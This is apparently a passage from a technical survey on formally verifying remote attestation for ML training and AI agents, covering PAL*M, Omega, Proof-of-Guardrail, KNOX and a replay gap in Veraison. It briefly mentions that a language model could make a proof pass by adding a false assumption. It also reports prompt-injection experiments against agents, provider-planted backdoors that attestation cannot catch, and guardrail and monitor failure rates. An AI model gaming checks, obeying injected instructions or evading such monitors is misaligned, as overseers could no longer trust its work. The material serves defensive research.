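Replays are excluded in the same way. `SignatureReady` is a linear fact, so each signing allows at most one acceptance. The challenge plays no part in this, because it comes from the network, no rule has the verifier create one, and `Verify` takes the expected challenge from `SignatureReady`. The paper's explanation that the regulator can detect a replay by its challenge is reasonable, but none of the printed lemmas tests it.

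For the case with a dataset in memory and a public output, the six lemmas rest on the following:

| Lemma | What it states | Why it holds in the printed model |
|---|---|---|
| `key_secrecy` | The attacker never learns the MAC key or the signing key | Hashes and signatures don't give away keys, and no rule sends the keys |
| `td_measurement_integrity` | Somebody installed the image named in an accepted quote | The image is handed from fact to fact, from `Start` to `Verify` |
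| `O_came_from_op_and_I` | The accepted output is `runOp(op, I)` | The rules write `runOp(op, I)` in the place of the output |
| `quote_authenticity` | The quoting enclave signed these hashes | `SignatureReady` comes only from the enclave, and the signature has to match the hashes |
| `quote_only_if_mac` | The MAC that the enclave checked is the right hash | The rule defines the MAC as that hash |
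| `input_measurement_integrity` | The virtual machine received these inputs | The inputs are handed from fact to fact |

Only `key_secrecy` depends on what the attacker can do with cryptography. `quote_only_if_mac` is true for any attacker because Tamarin replaces the name `mac` with its definition before the proof begins, so the lemma states only that a term equals itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues take it to guarantee that nobody has tampered with the report. That guarantee would need a different lemma, which states that whenever the enclave signs some hashes, a virtual machine has reported the same hashes earlier.

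In `quote_authenticity`, the signature check catches mismatched jobs. If the attacker delivered one job's report to the enclave while the `ReportReady` fact belonged to another job, the signed hashes would differ from those the verifier expects, and the check would fail. But the lemma doesn't need signatures to be unforgeable. If an analyst added a reveal rule for the signing key, the attacker could sign anything, and the lemma ought to fail. In the printed model it would still hold, because the verifier ignores any signature without a matching `SignatureReady` fact. Adding a reveal rule is therefore an easy way to test for this kind of fault.

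The fault looks easy to repair. The verifier would take everything from the network and check it against the enclave's public key, and the enclave would likewise do without `ReportReady`. The proof could then go roughly like this:

1. The signature is valid and the attacker doesn't know the signing key, so the enclave signed exactly these hashes.
2. The enclave signs only hashes that come with a correct MAC. The attacker doesn't know the MAC key either, so a virtual machine reported these hashes.
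3. In the symbolic model, equal hashes mean equal contents. The operation, inputs, challenge and output are therefore those of a real job.

With the verifier repaired, the main properties would probably still hold, this time because of the cryptography, so the protocol is probably sound despite the weak model. However, the repaired verifier would accept the same quote any number of times. To test for replays, an analyst would have to give the verifier a fresh challenge and a `Waiting` fact, as in the small protocol.

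In the cases with private outputs, the virtual machine publishes only a hash of the output, and an added lemma states that the attacker never learns the output itself. But the attacker supplied both `op` and `I`, so it could compute `runOp(op, I)`. With a dataset in memory, the lemma can hold only if the researchers declared `runOp` private, a Tamarin setting that prevents the attacker from applying a function. The paper doesn't print the declaration. On a real system, the hash of a test score would hide very little, since anyone could hash every possible score from 0% to 100% and find the match.

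### Datasets on disk

The other two cases replace `Execute` with a loop. The virtual machine asks the disk for record 1, receives whatever the attacker sends, adds it to a multiset, and moves on to record 2. In the printed rules, the stored values develop like this (`++` adds an entry to a multiset):

```
At the start:     output = runOp(op, 'empty')    records = 'empty'
After record b1:  output = runOp(op, b1)         records = 'empty' ++ <1, b1>
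After record b2:  output = runOp(op, b2)         records = 'empty' ++ <1, b1> ++ <2, b2>
```

The output depends only on the latest record. The rule that writes the report also requires the output to equal `runOp(op, records)`. This is true at the start, but after the first record it would require *b1* to equal a multiset that contains *b1*, which is impossible for a finite term. Later records have the same problem, so the rules as printed let the virtual machine report only on an empty dataset.

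The lemma about inputs in these cases begins "whenever the verifier accepts and the input is not empty". If the printed rules are the ones that Tamarin processed, that condition is never met, so the lemma holds vacuously. The same is true of the lemma that outputs stay private when the dataset is on disk, which also excludes empty datasets.

The printed rules may well contain an error that isn't in the real file. Applying `runOp` to the whole multiset instead of the latest record would remove the problem. Elsewhere, one rule produces a fact with four entries, but the next rule consumes it with three. The researchers mention helper lemmas that test whether the protocol functions, but they don't print them. An executability lemma that requires an accepted quote on at least one record would show whether the real file has the problem.

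The Tamarin model has a second problem, even if the listing is wrong on this point. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash because training draws records at random, but the Tamarin model always reads records 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Judging by the order of the entries in its facts, it even signs an ordinary running hash of the records, which the paper rejects for random sampling.

PAL*M connects the two kinds of hash with a restriction, which Tamarin assumes without proof. It requires that two jobs with the same multiset have read the records in the same order. This is false for the real system, since the cat, the dog and the owl give 16 in any order. The restriction is harmless in the model, where only one order exists, but PAL*M derives a lemma from it that equal multisets lead to equal outputs. In real training, that holds only if something else, such as a fixed random seed in the settings, determines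 the order.

The paper justifies the restriction with a hand proof of a different result, that an attacker who gets PAL\*M to accept a wrong record can also break the multiset hash, which should be infeasible. Suppose the disk supplies a wrong record and the final product still equals the reference value. The original dataset has exactly one record for each index, so it can't contain the wrong record paired with that index. The attacker has therefore found two different multisets with the same hash. This argument holds for any order of reading and is better evidence for PAL\*M's treatment of large datasets than the Tamarin lemmas are.

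With private outputs, Tamarin took 2.33 seconds when the dataset was in memory and 5.10 seconds when it was on disk. With public outputs, it took 89.2 seconds in memory and 65.7 seconds on disk. Chantasantitam and colleagues attribute the slowest time to a helper lemma that makes Tamarin go through every rule. The longest proof has 42 steps, far fewer than the longest proofs for SPDM and SEV-SNP. This is consistent with lemmas that follow from a chain of facts, though short proofs aren't suspicious in themselves.

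### What a valid quote tells a regulator

If the regulator holds a valid quote for fine-tuning that lists base model *x*, dataset *y* and resulting model *z*, it can conclude that a virtual machine with the stated measurement fine-tuned *x* on *y* using the stated settings and obtained *z*. This conclusion holds only if the hardware works as Intel and NVIDIA describe, nobody has extracted the signing key, and the measured software does what its reviewers think it does.

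The paper excludes physical attacks and leaves side channels, such as timing or power use that gives away a key, to other defences. These exclusions matter when the regulator distrusts the supplier, because the supplier may have the server in its own building. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys by tapping a server's memory bus, and a supplier with such a key could sign a false training history.

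Chantasantitam (2026), in *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, also points out that PAL\*M can't detect an attacker who corrupts the weights in memory after they are loaded, because it measures software and data when it loads them. A second system, EVOLVE, is meant to detect such attacks by checking, while the program runs, that only the right part of it changes the output. Chantasantitam has tried EVOLVE on a program that routes requests between classifiers, a much simpler task than running a language model.

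The quote also doesn't establish whether *y* is a suitable dataset. To know that *y* contains no records from patients who refused consent, the regulator needs either a certifier who has checked or a further attested operation that searches *y* for such records.

The quotes also may not cover the full history of *x*. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned a downloaded copy of Llama-3.1-8B, so their chain of quotes begins with the fine-tuning. It can show what they added to the model but not what Meta trained it on. To rule out a prohibited dataset altogether, a regulator needs a chain that starts with an attested run of the original training.

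The regulator also cannot infer that the hospital is using *z* without quotes that cover the answers and contain the same model hash. A supplier could have fine-tuned twenty models and attested only the one that scored best, because each quote describes one job and does not show how many others were run.

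## Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting AI agents

Suppose the hospital replaces its summarising model with an agent that also files the summary and emails the patient's doctor. The model, the agent's instructions and the email tool may each come from a different company, and everything runs on somebody else's server. Omega returns each of an agent's results with a report covering the model, the agent's code, the policy, the input and the output. Its designers used Tamarin to prove that a valid report comes from a genuine Omega system that handled the request with the stated software.

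The proof does not show whether the agent behaved well. Proof-of-Guardrail and KNOX partly address this by attesting the checks on an agent's behaviour.

### Many agents in one virtual machine

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed Omega for servers with AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be simpler, but starting one took about 18 seconds in their measurements, and AMD's processors support only about 500 per server. Omega instead runs many agents in one virtual machine and separates them with AMD's privilege levels, which let software at a higher level deny lower levels access to its memory:

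- At the highest level, a small trusted monitor contains a virtual TPM.
- At the middle level, a platform handles the GPU and storage, and an orchestrator starts the agents and checks their actions.
- At the lowest level are the agents and the service that runs the language model.

Agents have no direct network access. To use a tool or contact another agent, they send a request to the orchestrator, which checks it against a policy and forwards or refuses it. A policy might allow emails only to listed addresses, limit purchases to one per task, or require the user's confirmation before a payment. The check runs outside the agent, so an agent misled by a malicious document can't turn it off.

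### Platform attestation and the per-request report

Before sending any patient data, the hospital attests the platform:

1. When the virtual machine starts, AMD's hardware measures the monitor. The virtual TPM then records measurements of the firmware and the platform software, and startup continues only if they match the monitor's reference values.
2. The platform checks the GPU's evidence and opens an encrypted SPDM session with it.
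3. The hospital sends a nonce.
4. The platform generates a Diffie-Hellman key pair and obtains a report from AMD's Secure Processor. The report covers the nonce, a hash of the GPU's evidence and a hash of the Diffie-Hellman public key.
5. The hospital checks all the evidence and generates a key pair of its own. Both sides compute a shared key, which will encrypt the hospital's requests.

The hospital does this once. Each request then goes like this:

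1. The hospital sends the request with a new nonce and its own policy.
2. If this is the first request for this agent, Omega fetches the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights and the agent provider's policy from a registry. It hashes each of them and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
3. The agent does its work.
4. Omega hashes the input, the hospital's policy and the result. It combines these hashes with the stored ones and the nonce in a report, and sends the report back with the result.

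Bodea and colleagues call this "differential attestation", because each report needs new measurements only for what has changed. They measured these average delays over 100 runs:

| What Omega attests | Delay | When |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | 8.3 s | Once per user |
| The model | 15.6 s | At first use |
| The agent | 1.6 s | At first use |
| The input and output | about 0.2 s | Every request |

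Attestation therefore takes about 26 seconds for the first request and a fifth of a second for later ones. Later requests are faster because Omega reuses the hash of the weights, whereas PAL\*M recomputes it for each separately attested answer. So Omega's user has to trust that nothing has changed the weights in memory since they were hashed.

### The two properties proved in Tamarin

The Tamarin models allow any number of users, Omega instances and requests at once. The property for platform attestation, in the notation used for the small protocol, is:

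```
All U cG s #i. AttU(U, cG, s) @i
  ==> (Ex #j. AttG(cG, s) @j)
      & not (Ex #k. K(s) @k)
```

`AttU` records that user *U* trusts the key *s* to secure a channel to an Omega instance with configuration *cG*. `AttG` records that an instance with that configuration established *s* with some user. So whenever a user trusts a key, a genuine Omega instance with the expected configuration also has that key, and the attacker never learns it.

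This property rules out the relay attack on attested TLS, in which the client and the attested server ended up with different keys. It doesn't rule out the diversion, because `AttG` specifies a configuration, not a particular machine. The property would still hold if an attacker connected the hospital to an identical Omega instance in another country.

The formula also restricts when the hospital can trust *s*. In step 5, the hospital can compute *s* before Omega receives the hospital's public key. If the hospital trusted *s* then, an attacker could drop the message carrying the public key, `AttG` would never occur, and the property would fail. The model therefore presumably records `AttU` only after Omega has replied using the new key.

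The property for the per-request report is:

```
All U r d cG cApp #i #j. AttD(U, r, d, cG) @i & Req(r, cApp) @j
  ==> (Ex #k. Exe(d, r, cG, cApp) @k & k < i)
      & not (Ex #l. K(r) @l)
      & not (Ex #l. K(d) @l)
```

`AttD` means that the user has verified the report and accepts *d* as the result of request *r*. `Req` means that *r* requires the application configuration *cApp*, which comprises the agent's code, model, data and policy. `Exe` means that Omega computed *d* for *r* with that configuration. In words, whenever the hospital accepts a result, a genuine Omega instance has already computed it for that request, using the software the request required, and the attacker never learns the request or the result.

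The attestation protocol doesn't include the agent's tool calls, so the secrecy proof doesn't cover them. A real agent may have to put patient data into an email or a database query, and whether that data stays private depends on the tools and the policy, which the proof doesn't cover either.

Tamarin verified both properties in roughly 200 seconds on a server with 500 GB of memory.

### Compromised parties

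Bodea and colleagues also added rules that let the attacker compromise a party. Like the reveal rule for the small protocol, these rules mark the party as compromised and publish all its secrets on the network.

The printed formulas make no exception for such parties, and without one they should be false. The attacker could wait until the hospital trusts *s* and then compromise the hospital. This would publish the hospital's secrets, including the key *s*, so `K(s)` would hold. The models that Tamarin checked therefore presumably contain an exception or restriction that the paper leaves out.

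Its wording matters, as it did for anonymous attestation with TPMs, because with an exception for any compromised party, a single compromised user would void the guarantee for everyone else. Bodea and colleagues say they will release Omega publicly, and this line would be the first thing to check in the model files.

### What the proof takes as given

The models assume that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works, so they inherit any weakness in it. For example, the chip identifiers and firmware versions in SEV-SNP reports are unreliable when a guest can migrate.

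They also assume a secure, attested channel between Omega and the registry. This assumption matters more to the companies that supply the agents than to the hospital. If an attacker replaced the model on its way from the registry, Omega would hash the replacement, and the hospital could see that the hash was wrong. The registry also holds proprietary instructions and weights, whose owners need to know that the machine collecting them is a genuine Omega instance. Attested TLS has failed in this kind of channel.

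The researchers analysed Omega's platform attestation and agent execution in separate models. The second stage relies on the key from the first, so the two results hold for the combined protocol only if neither stage's messages can interfere with the other stage. Separate proofs of SPDM's modes missed an attack that used this kind of interference. Omega's stages are much simpler than SPDM's, and I don't know of any attack that combines them, but a combined model would still be worth building because the existing ones take only minutes to check.

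Finally, the model treats each Omega instance as a single party that is honest unless the attacker compromises the whole instance. A real instance contains agents that Omega doesn't trust. The privilege levels are supposed to stop those agents from changing the stored hashes or the policy checks, and trusted boot is supposed to show that the right platform software is in control.

Bodea and colleagues state that the tested prototype "lacks VMPL-based isolation" (VMPLs are AMD's privilege levels) and that they ran their evaluation without trusted boot. They estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's running time. The missing isolation therefore hardly affects their performance results, which put Omega 5–20% ahead of separate confidential virtual machines and 36% behind ordinary containers. It matters more for the security claim,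 because nobody has shown that a hostile agent in a working Omega system cannot tamper with the evidence about itself.

The guarantee also weakens when agents on different systems work together. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, counts Omega among the more complete designs but finds that it doesn't fully solve freshness or the tracing of results through long chains of agents. Suppose the hospital's agent has attested a pharmacy's agent, which has attested an insurer's. According to the survey, no complete method exists for deciding when the hospital may rely on the insurer's agent.

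### What a hash leaves open

In Omega's threat model, a component that passes its check "behaves according to its attested measurement". This assumption is reasonable for a simple program, since somebody can read the code and work out what it will do. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from them how the model will respond to an instruction hidden in a patient's letter. The hospital can use the hash to confirm that it has the model it asked for. An attested test score, which PAL\*M can supply, adds some evidence about behaviour, but only on the questions in the test.

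Bodea and colleagues list backdoors planted by model providers among the attacks Omega addresses, and give attestation of the model as the defence. Attestation stops somebody from substituting a tampered copy. But if the provider trained the backdoor into the official version, the official hash is the hash of the backdoored model, and every check passes.

Policies are easier to read than weights, but a hash doesn't show that a policy is right either. Suppose a policy is meant to allow the tool `buy_item` only while the number of calls to it is below a limit, but its author misspells the tool's name in the call count. The count would presumably stay at zero, so the limit would never stop the agent from buying. Omega's report would still correctly identify the policy, and both Tamarin properties would hold.

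Bodea and colleagues tested policies by experiment, giving agents simulated tools and placing malicious instructions in their context. They tried five types of attack, with 20 user prompts each. With the open model GPT OSS 120B and no policy, the attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time, depending on the type. With a policy written for each type, none succeeded, although for one type this relied on the user's confirmation. Checking a policy took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's response.

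Blocking the harmful action didn't always lead to the right one. The same model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use and 71% under attack. Turning the policy on raised the figure under attack only to 81%. A smaller DeepSeek model made the correct call for 76% of prompts in normal use, 18% under attack, and 27% under attack with the policy on. A hospital could therefore hold a valid report from an agent that broke no rule but still got the task wrong.

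### Proof-of-Guardrail

Many developers say that a guardrail, a filter for harmful or false output, checks their agent's answers. Users can't see whether it does, and developers don't want to publish their agents to prove it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* proposes attesting the guardrail while keeping the agent private:

1. The developer starts a public program in a TEE. The program contains the guardrail and controls everything that goes into and out of the agent. The hardware measures it.
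2. The developer loads the private agent into the program. The hardware doesn't measure the agent.
3. A user sends an input *x*. The agent produces a response *r*, which has to pass through the guardrail.
4. The program requests a quote containing its own measurement and a hash of *x* and *r*.
5. The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code, and checks it along with the signature and the hash.

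The researchers built Proof-of-Guardrail for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so users have to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which looks up factual claims on the web.

A verifier detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 trials, and a changed byte in the quote or an altered response in all 100 trials of each. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25–38% slower. Producing a quote took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The cost rose from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents because the TEE needed a larger rented machine.

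The guardrails themselves did less well. On a set of real chat messages, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Loki caught 81% of false statements, but 29% of the statements it marked as false were true. A user who receives a valid proof with an answer therefore knows that a guardrail checked the answer, but the guardrail may have missed a problem.

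Llama Guard also ran outside the TEE, at OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. The measured program contained the code that requested a verdict, but the weights that produced it were on someone else's machine. The researchers point out that the public code shows exactly which outside services the program calls, and they leave users to decide whether to trust those services. In this setup, the quote proves that the program consulted a service offering Llama Guard, but not that Llama Guard ran.

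The demonstration on Telegram also gives a weaker guarantee, because its quote covers the agent's response but not the user's input. A developer could therefore show a genuine attested answer under a different question. In the example shown, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent replies with an attested "No" and its reasons. That answer would be hard to misuse because it repeats the sum and the token's name, but a short "yes" or "no" would be easier.

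The Proof-of-Guardrail paper warns against interpreting or advertising the system as proof of safety, because guardrails make mistakes and a malicious developer may find ways around one whose code is public. A flaw in the measured program could also let the private agent escape the guardrail, so the paper suggests accepting only agents that consist of text instructions without executable code. Finally, it advises users to demand proofs for guardrails that the research community considers good. Most users can't judge a guardrail from its code, so they would be trusting that community's opinion.

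### Exact checks and a judge in KNOX

The KNOX sandbox separates checks that a program can decide exactly from those that need judgment. Before an agent starts, a planning model lists the tool calls the task should require. The monitor then compares a hash of each call the agent proposes with a hash of the call expected at that point, and blocks any mismatch. In tests with three models as the agent, this check blocked every deviation and allowed every expected call.

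Even an exact check depends on the quality of the plan, which also comes from a language model. If the plan includes an unwise action, the monitor will allow that action because it matches.

Compliance with privacy law can't be reduced to comparing hashes. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a hospital's scheduling agent that sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company instead, a different legal provision would apply and the outcome could change. KNOX reduces each disclosure to its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and purpose, and asks a second language model whether the law permits it. The results varied with the model that acted as the agent:

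| Agent's model | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, nearly one in five unlawful disclosures went through. Each would have come with valid evidence that the stated judge had found it lawful. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's accuracy is "empirically evaluated and not proven".

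KNOX's evidence also has a gap on the exact side. A tool can make requests to the operating system that bypass the monitor, so KNOX also installs filters in the operating system for each task. In a test of 100 forbidden requests, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and the monitor and filters together stopped all of them. But the TDX quote doesn't directly show that the filters were in place. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the filters to the measurements. They argue informally that KNOX is secure and give no proof in Tamarin or a similar tool.

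Other researchers are also trying to attest conduct. The AEGIS system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the job it was authorised to do. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes "attested reasoning", in which a language model in a TEE inspects a company's private files and gives an outsider signed answers to true-or-false questions. Tamarin proofs cover the protocol's secrecy, authentication and non-repudiation (neither side can later deny its part in the exchange), but not whether the answers are right.

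Rowstron tested the idea on the code behind 21 research papers, using an emulated TEE. The system assessed each codebase twice, the second time with the wrong paper, and correctly reported every mismatch. Three other questions, such as whether the code was complete and tested, were about the code alone. The code hadn't changed, but 18 of the 63 verdicts on those questions did. Rowstron found that most of the changed verdicts were borderline cases, but in a real deployment the answers behind both sets of verdicts would have carried valid signatures.

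## Project Veraison's nonce check: from a proved model to running code and real cryptography

A protocol model usually describes a verifier that makes every check the protocol requires, but the code of a real verifier may omit one. In June 2026, Anton Sokolov found that part of Project Veraison, open-source software for verifying attestations, never compared the nonce in a TPM's quote with the nonce it had sent. An attacker could therefore replay an old quote, as if the protocol had no nonce.

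### The missing comparison

The chip designer Arm started Veraison and later donated it to the Confidential Computing Consortium, according to Arm's *Veraison*. The software opens a session with an attester, sends it a nonce and receives the evidence. Each kind of evidence has its own plug-in, called a scheme, which examines it. Veraison then returns a signed result with a status such as "affirming" or "contraindicated" (roughly, "do not trust this").

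Sokolov's earlier experiment with an emulated TPM used a small purpose-built program as the verifier. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) replaced that program with Veraison. The evidence concerned a single tool call by an AI agent. Sokolov stored a hash of the call's outcome in one of the TPM's registers and requested a quote over the registers and the session's nonce.

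| Evidence | The small program | Veraison's TPM scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine and fresh | accepts | affirming |
| A different outcome in the register | rejects | contraindicated |
| One byte of the signed data changed | rejects | contraindicated |
| An old quote in a new session | rejects | makes no check |

To find out why the last case had no counterpart in Veraison, Sokolov searched the scheme's source code for any use of the nonce and found none. The TPM puts the nonce in a signed field called `ExtraData`, which the scheme decoded but never used. The omission is easy to overlook because Veraison's signed result does contain a nonce. But Veraison copies that nonce from its own session record, so it shows what Veraison sent, not what the TPM signed.

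Sokolov's article describes the unmodified scheme as accepting a replayed quote, but *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), a later draft for the IETF, states that the run "submitted no stale replay". The evidence for the gap is therefore the source code. This is good evidence, because a scheme that never checks the nonce can't tell an old quote from a new one. Sokolov did try a replay on a repaired copy, which rated the same quote "affirming" in its own session and "contraindicated" in a later one.

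Sokolov also read the code of four other schemes. One of them, a second TPM scheme called `parsec-tpm`, has the same gap. The other three, for AMD SEV-SNP and two Arm platforms, compare the nonces, so the gap wouldn't have affected a hospital that used Veraison to check an AMD machine's own attestation report.

The repair adds one line of code that makes the contents of `ExtraData` available to Veraison's policies, and a short policy that compares them with the session's nonce. A policy that compared the two nonces directly as text would reject most fresh quotes, because Veraison writes one with the characters `+` and `/` where the other has `-` and `_`. A random 32-byte nonce contains at least one of these characters about 74% of the time.

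Sokolov reported the gap to the project on June 28. On July 10 a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available and adds tests for replays, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the policy, so an operator who installs the change may still have to write the comparison. Sokolov calls the gap a missing check in a reference scheme, not a flaw in a production service. That description is fair, but developers copy reference code, as the spread of TLS-a showed.

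The test was also artificial because Veraison compares the registers with a fixed reference value, so Sokolov had to supply the hash of the agent's record in advance. A working agent produces a new record, and so a new register value, with every action. In the later draft, Sokolov proposes that the verifier start from an approved register value, compute the value that results from adding the new record, and compare it with the quote.

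### Why a protocol proof could not have caught it

In the small protocol's rule `Accept`, the verifier checks a signature over `<~n, m>`, where `~n` comes from its own `Waiting` fact. Using the same name in both places requires the nonces to match, so anyone who writes the rule in the natural way includes the check without thinking about it or writing a separate comparison.

A rule that matched Veraison's code would need a second name:

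```
rule Accept_as_coded:
  [ Waiting($D, ~n), !Pk($D, pkD), In(<signed_n, m, sig>) ]
  --[ Eq(verify(sig, <signed_n, m>, pkD), true),
      Commit($D, ~n, m) ]->
  [ ]
```

With this rule, `agreement` is false. Suppose the device signs nonce *n1* while healthy, and somebody then infects it. The verifier sends *n2*, and the attacker answers with the old quote and *n1*. The signature is valid for *n1*, so the rule fires and records `Commit(D, n2, m)`, although the device never signed *n2*.

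Tamarin can therefore represent the mistake, but only if the analyst models the code. Analysts mostly work from the standard, which requires the comparison. A proof about the verifier described in the standard remains correct even if real verifiers omit the check.

Developers can also omit the nonce check in many places. Trustee, another open-source verifier, needs separate checking code for each of four platforms: Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on ordinary servers, and the same two technologies behind a virtual TPM in Microsoft's cloud.

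### Turning the model into a specification for the code

Arquint, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Sound Verification of Security Protocols*, close this gap by using the Tamarin model as the specification for a program. Their tool turns the model into a separate specification for each party, listing which messages that party may send and receive at each point. A prover that works on source code then checks each party's program against its specification. They use Gobra for Go and VeriFast for Java.

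The specifications rely on permissions. A program needs a permission for every message it sends or receives, and using the permission consumes it, much as a Tamarin rule consumes a linear fact. The permissions exist only in the proof and have no effect on the running program. For the verifier in the small protocol, with a message added to report its decision, the check would go roughly like this:

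1. The program sends nonce *n*. The specification now permits it to receive an answer.
2. The specification permits the program to report "affirming" only if the answer contains *D*'s signature over *n* and a measurement.
3. At the line that reports "affirming", Gobra tries to prove that this condition holds. If the program has checked the signature and compared the nonces, the proof can succeed. If the program has skipped the comparison, Gobra has no way to establish that the signature covers *n*, and it reports an error.

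Veraison's schemes are written in Go, so Gobra is at least the right kind of tool for them. But the proposed repair puts the comparison in a policy written in Rego, which Gobra couldn't check.

In their main theorem, Arquint and colleagues prove that if every party's program meets its specification, then the programs running together, with the attacker on the network, can produce only traces that the Tamarin model also allows. Any lemma that holds for all the model's traces therefore holds for the programs too. The theorem doesn't cover properties that compare two versions of a model, such as the anonymity of a device's owner.

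Tamarin's messages are terms, while a program handles bytes, and different terms can become the same bytes. If a program joins two fields without marking where the first one ends, the pairs ("ab", "c") and ("a", "bc") both become "abc", and an attacker might pass off one as the other. The method therefore requires that whenever the received bytes look like the expected message, the underlying term has the expected form. The researchers assume this for cryptographic operations, since collisions should be extremely rare, and recommend proving it for message formats.

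### From WireGuard to Amazon's agent

The largest program in the 2022 work is the official Go version of WireGuard, a virtual private network protocol that is also built into the Linux kernel. Tamarin proved that the two parties agree on their session keys and that the keys stay secret even if an attacker later steals the parties' long-term secrets. Gobra then checked the code for both parties in under three minutes each. The verified code can still exchange messages with the official version.

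The researchers first had to simplify the program by removing its denial-of-service protection, load balancing and statistics collection. They also wrote small wrappers around the cryptographic and network functions and assumed that the wrapped functions match their descriptions. The proof does not cover the code that sets up keys and network connections.

The researchers wrote a deliberately faulty version of the Diffie-Hellman exchange that sends the secret number itself. The prover rejected it because the specification does not permit the program to send that message.

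These proofs apply only if the researchers verify the whole program, because code unrelated to the protocol could write a key to a log file and make the protocol proof worthless. Verifying a whole program is too much work when it has hundreds of thousands of lines. In *The Secrets Must Not Flow*, Arquint, Kishor and colleagues (2025) therefore separate a small core, which runs the protocol, from the rest of the program. Gobra checks the core. For the rest, an automatic analysis follows secret data through the program and reports an error if that data could affect anything the program sends or prints. Other automatic checks ensure that the rest of the program doesn't interfere with the core's memory.

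They tried this method, called Diodon, on Amazon's Systems Manager Agent, which customers use to manage their rented servers. The agent has over 100,000 lines of code, and one part of it opens encrypted sessions for typing commands on a remote machine. The table compares the programs:

| | Diffie-Hellman, Go version (2022) | WireGuard (2022) | Amazon's agent (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code checked with Gobra | 106 | 608 | 750 |
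| Lines of specification and proof | 1,015 | 3,936 | 3,825 |
| Of these, lines the tools generated | 623 | 1,241 | 1,064 |

For Amazon's agent, the Tamarin model took up to two person-months, the core up to three, and the automatic analyses up to another two. The analyses run in minutes. The total was under seven person-months for about 1% of the code plus automatic checks on the rest. Amazon can spare that much labor, but most developers of verification plug-ins probably can't.

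The work found mistakes in unreleased versions. Tamarin found a man-in-the-middle attack that worked because the signatures didn't name the intended recipient. The TPM standard had a similar flaw, since nothing in the answer identified the chip. Trying to prove that the core was memory-safe exposed a timing error between two concurrent parts of the program. Arquint and colleagues note that a test would have found it only if a message had arrived at exactly the wrong moment.

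The proof for Amazon's agent still rests on a good deal of trust:

- The researchers assume that no timing errors of this kind exist outside the core, that an older protocol in the same program is switched off, and that the program doesn't use certain features of Go in ways that defeat the analyses.
- The analyses raised some false alarms, which the researchers examined and overrode by hand. They left one of the conditions for combining the two kinds of proof unchecked.
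- They verified only the agent. The Tamarin properties concern both ends of the session, so a full guarantee needs the same work on the customer's software.

A proof about source code helps the hospital only if the server runs a program built from that source. For the hospital to check this through attestation, somebody has to build the program, hash it and publish the hash as the reference value.

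### What a language model could safely write

The proof about Amazon's agent needed about five lines of specification and annotation, mostly written by a person, for every line of the core. Language models are an obvious way to reduce that work. The neural network that chooses Tamarin's proof steps doesn't reduce it, because it works only on a model somebody has already written.

If the language model suggests a wrong intermediate step, Gobra rejects it and the only loss is time. But Gobra accepts descriptions of library functions without proof, as Tamarin accepts restrictions, so a language model could make a proof succeed by adding a false description. A reviewer therefore has to read every assumption.

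Protocol models written by a language model need even more care, because no tool checks that a protocol model matches the real system. If a language model wrote a verifier's rules from the TPM standard, it would very likely include the nonce comparison, and Tamarin would then prove properties of a protocol that Veraison's scheme didn't implement. It would be more useful to have the language model write the rules from the code, and a person could check the result by comparing the two versions of `Accept`.

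### How likely is a forgery?

Even a program that implements the model exactly uses real cryptography, where an attacker who guesses a signature has a tiny chance of being right. A computational proof accounts for this by putting an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. It treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with a limited running time.

For the small protocol with 128-bit nonces, the limits are easy to work out by hand:

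```
Pr[agreement fails]            ≤  N · F
Pr[injective agreement fails]  ≤  N · F  +  q² / 2^129
```

Here *N* is the number of devices, *q* is the number of challenges the verifier sends, and *F* is the best chance any attacker has of forging a given device's signature in the available time.

The first line holds because a violation of agreement requires a forgery. If the verifier accepts a nonce and measurement that the device never signed, the attacker has produced a valid signature on a new message. The factor *N* appears because the attacker may target any of the *N* devices.

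The second line adds the chance that the verifier picks the same nonce twice. Among *q* challenges there are fewer than *q*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^128. With a trillion challenges, the added term is less than one in 600 trillion. Tamarin's proof leaves this term out because fresh values in its model never repeat.

*F* is the weak point because nobody has proved that it is small for the signature schemes in use. Cryptographers argue that forging a signature would require solving a mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. PAL\*M's hand proof about its multiset hash similarly shows that anyone who can deceive the system can also break the hash.

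Bruno Blanchet, who created ProVerif, also wrote CryptoVerif, a tool that helps produce computational proofs. The user states an assumption for each cryptographic operation, and CryptoVerif calculates an upper bound on the probability of an attack from the probabilities of breaking those operations. Its results are more precise than Tamarin's, but computational proofs are much harder to automate. They also wouldn't have exposed the gap in Veraison, because the analyst still has to write down what the verifier checks.

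### Tamarin with imperfect cryptography

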